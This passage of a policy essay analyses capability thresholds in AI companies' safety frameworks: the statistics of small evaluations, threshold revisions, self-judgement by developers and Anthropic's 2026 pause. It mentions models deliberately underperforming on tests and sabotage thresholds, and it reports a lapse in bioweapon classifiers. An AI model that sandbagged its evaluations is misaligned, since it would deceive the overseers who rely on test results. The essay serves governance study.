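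A rule can combine the two methods. A company might leave the tier immediately if its signal fell below 80% of the entry threshold, or after two consecutive years below the entry threshold. A company could then leave quickly after a large fall but not after a small fluctuation, and one year above the threshold would not subject it to extra duties indefinitely. If SB 53 used this rule, the developer with revenue of $490 million in 2027 would stay in the tier in 2028, and would leave in 2029 only if its 2028 revenue was also $500 million or less.

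The longer stay would make some developers more reluctant to cross the line, for the reasons given in the discussion of avoidance. California and New York instead base status on the previous year's revenue, so two frontier developers with the same revenue always have the same status, though that status can change every January.

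## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Revenue and compute are fairly easy to check, but neither shows what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues wanted safety measures to depend mainly on capabilities, and several AI companies have tried this in their safety frameworks. Each framework describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and specifies safeguards for models that have them. The signal is a set of test results, but the threshold is a description, so somebody has to judge whether the results show that a model has crossed it.

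### Three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds:

1. A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
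3. AI systems have enough access and ability that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

Anthropic calls the first two CB-1 and CB-2. For models at CB-1, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards, which include measures against model theft and classifiers that block dangerous requests. For models at CB-2, it promises to extend such protections to more kinds of use.

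Crossing a threshold used to have firmer consequences. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It promises to delay development or release only for models past the fourth threshold, and only in two situations. Either Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

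The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the report must also be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps a more direct link between tests and release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines its two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could introduce new ways. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards,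 and senior management makes the final decision. The current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (third version, September 2025) uses "critical capability levels". It is the only one of the three frameworks that also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, to give the company time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

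| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | Four, in words | High and Critical | Critical capability levels |
| Earlier warning | CB-1 comes before CB-2, but automated research has no earlier level | High comes before Critical | An alert threshold below each critical level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
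| Before release | A risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, from High upwards | An approved argument that the model is safe, once it reaches a critical level |

Anthropic acknowledges the gap in the second row and says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter safeguards.

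### What 40 out of 50 can show

Even if a company did choose a score as its threshold, a test would often fail to show which side of it a model was on. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can complete at least 80% of a certain kind of task. The company tries it on 50 tasks, and it completes 40, which is exactly 80%. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

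or 5.7 percentage points here. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 11 points, so the model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. To get the margin down to three points, the company would need about 680 tasks. Tasks that test dangerous knowledge are expensive to write and grade, so most tests are much smaller.

A company usually makes this decision once for each model, so the error can leave a model on the wrong side of the threshold for as long as people use it, whereas a noisy gate score makes safeguards switch on and off.

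A safety margin reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model. The company might apply safeguards to any model that completes at least 35 tasks (70%). The next table shows the chance that a model receives safeguards under each rule.

| True success rate | Safeguards from 40 tasks | Safeguards from 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 70% | 8% | 57% |
| 75% | 26% | 84% |
| 80% | 58% | 97% |
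| 85% | 88% | 99.8% |

Without a margin, a model just dangerous enough to need safeguards goes without them 42% of the time. The margin reduces this to 3%, but it also increases false alarms. A model with a true rate of 75%, which does not need safeguards, now gets them 84% of the time instead of 26%. Classifiers then block some users' harmless questions about biology or computer security.

Another approach is to apply safeguards unless the company can rule out danger. If that means the whole 95% range must lie below 80%, a 50-task test rules out danger only for models that complete 33 tasks (66%) or fewer, while a 500-task test does so for scores up to about 76%. This gives the company a reason to test thoroughly, because a small test leaves more harmless models with unnecessary safeguards. A rule that applied safeguards only after a test had proved danger would give the company a reason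 to test less, because a small test is less likely to prove danger.

Neither rule helps if the test consistently underestimates the model. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy changelog that some of its early tests left out basic methods of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A model might also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI lists among its areas of research. Adding more tasks to the test would reduce random error in the score but would not correct the underestimate.

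The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer so that tests would give warning well before further scaling produced a dangerous model. The company later admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer. It dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. This left outsiders with no way to check how far "sufficiently far away" was.

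### Decisions close to the line

Anthropic first used the "rule out danger" approach for a major release on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed this threshold, and it called the step precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the lower standard.

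The doubt about the lower weapons threshold has since mostly disappeared. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from the same month, also concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It places the model below CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

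In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to work on difficult scientific problems, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes several of the results:

- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
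- Of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model.

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision, but the time saved suggests that the model was getting closer to the threshold. The sample was also small. If the 16 participants are treated as a random sample, 13 out of 16 gives a 95% range of about 57% to 93% for the true share. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents, agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but complains that Anthropic does not explain what result would have changed its mind. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

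Anthropic has handled uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It added safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out danger. When it assessed Fable 5.1 against the CB-2 threshold, it admitted some uncertainty but left its safeguards unchanged. It may have had different amounts of doubt in the two cases, and Fable 5.1 already had strong biology safeguards, so treating it as a CB-2 model might have changed little. But Anthropic has published no rule for how much doubt should trigger new safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard both times.

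OpenAI faced a similar decision on 7 August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical capability. Under the framework, a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI announced this conclusion the day after reaching it, which is good evidence that a company will sometimes report an inconvenient result quickly. It later released Astra with stricter limits on cybersecurity requests from higher-risk accounts.

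The case also exposed a weakness in the framework. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and the framework did not specify how confident the company had to be in its safeguards. A threshold gives less protection if the company has not decided how to respond before a model crosses it.

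### Removing safeguards and changing thresholds

A released model's abilities rarely fall, so these frameworks have little need for a lower exit threshold like the one the SEC uses for public companies. A company may still want to remove safeguards if better tests show that a model was never dangerous, or if society has become better protected against the threat.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. The current policy contains no procedure for doing this. For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time", so the safeguards that were provisional are now a minimum. It may change other safeguards it has described in a risk report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure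 that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

OpenAI's framework lets it relax requirements in response to what other companies do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A model could therefore lose some of its protection even if its abilities and test results had not changed. Google DeepMind's 2025 version appears to have no specific rule for lifting safeguards once a model has reached a critical level.

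Companies often loosen a safeguard by retraining the classifier, which doesn't require changing the model's status. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version still blocked sensitive work such as virology and toxicology. Retraining is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it can change users' experience a great deal while the model's status stays the same.

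Safeguards can also lapse without anyone deciding to remove them, so a rule for when they may end is of little use unless somebody also checks that they are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company downgraded the verdict it had given in its February risk report.

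The thresholds themselves have changed often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the main changes are:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reaching a certain level of autonomy prompts more testing instead of automatic safeguards | The ability did not justify ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The threats in question did not depend on them |
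| February 2026 | The company no longer commits to the strictest safeguards regardless of competitors | Pausing alone could leave less careful companies in front |
| May 2026 | A revised threshold for new weapons | The new wording fits the threat better |
| July 2026 | A revised threshold for automated research | The earlier wording was hard to apply |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Opus 4 became the first model to need the security standard. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models had not crossed an older threshold for automated research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. A company is bound to find the faults in a definition when it first has to apply it, so the timing does not prove that Anthropic moved a threshold to avoid crossing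 it. But a company also has the most to gain from a looser definition at that point.

Anthropic's July revision sets the threshold at a doubling in the rate of AI progress compared with earlier trends, and this choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses it. If developers normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, counting both computation and better methods, a doubled rate would mean an improvement of about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. But if progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, the model has not crossed the threshold. AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than the earlier trend.

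METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. Mowshowitz therefore objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. But Anthropic defines the threshold by the speed of overall progress, and notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double that speed. Its reading of its own rule is reasonable, but the objection to the rule itself is stronger, because AI could be doing much of the work of building its successors before the overall trend clearly changed.

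OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its framework in 2025. It argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that other policies, such as limits on political campaigning, would cover it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the first version had a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Once a company removes a category, no future test result can trigger the safeguards that went with it.

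### Companies as their own judges

These examples support the criticisms that the company that profits from releasing a model decides whether it is dangerous, and that it can rewrite the standard it uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded part of the first point, writing of the company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted this line because it distinguishes a report's length from its completeness.

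Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees receive the full risk report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the board must approve any change to the policy. The company publishes a list of changes with each new version of the policy, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on the changes to the weapons and research thresholds. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

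A risk report's conclusions require outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed that threshold, so if it wrongly decides that a model has not, the review that might have corrected the mistake is not required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, which partly addresses this problem.

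The company has since gone beyond the policy by giving METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access to its models. This answers the criticism better than another internal procedure would, because outsiders can look beyond the evidence the company chooses to publish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at all frontier companies.

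Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports those three measures but thinks disputes over whether a model is too dangerous are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. Lifland would still rather have a government make such decisions than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. A government could make mistakes, but it would not be deciding whether to release its own product.

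Companies do not always seem to decide in their own favour. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 before it had shown they were necessary, and OpenAI publicly reported a possible Critical result. In 2026 Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". But most of these decisions let the company keep selling its models with extra protection, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if crossing a threshold meant giving up a product for a year.

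### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. It came in the same month as the general release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

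Outsiders cannot check whether the condition for ending the pause has been met. Amodei gave no figure for the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers must catch, no limit on false alarms and no date. Anthropic could end the pause after a large or small improvement without contradicting the announcement.

Anthropic could commit to a measurable condition, such as resuming releases only after an outside group had tried 1,000 new attacks and the classifiers had blocked them all. Even then, the true failure rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The company would also need a limit on wrongly blocked requests, since a classifier that blocked everything would otherwise pass. The required score could be public, but there are good reasons to keep the attacks themselves secret, because otherwise Anthropic could train its classifiers to stop those and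 little else.

The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to a separate measure, a delay in pretraining the next model from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is too slow. The delay has a clear minimum length, but the standard for resuming pretraining is unclear. One commenter on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time for later stages of training. The embedded evaluators might be able to answer that question, which can't be settled from the announcement alone.

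Anthropic's third measure is much easier to check. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Anyone with access to the company's records could verify this dwell time by counting the days. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, compared with two or three days for the six-week pause in pretraining. These estimates come from an uncertain model of future progress, but they suggest that a short wait applied to every model could cause more delay than one longer pause.
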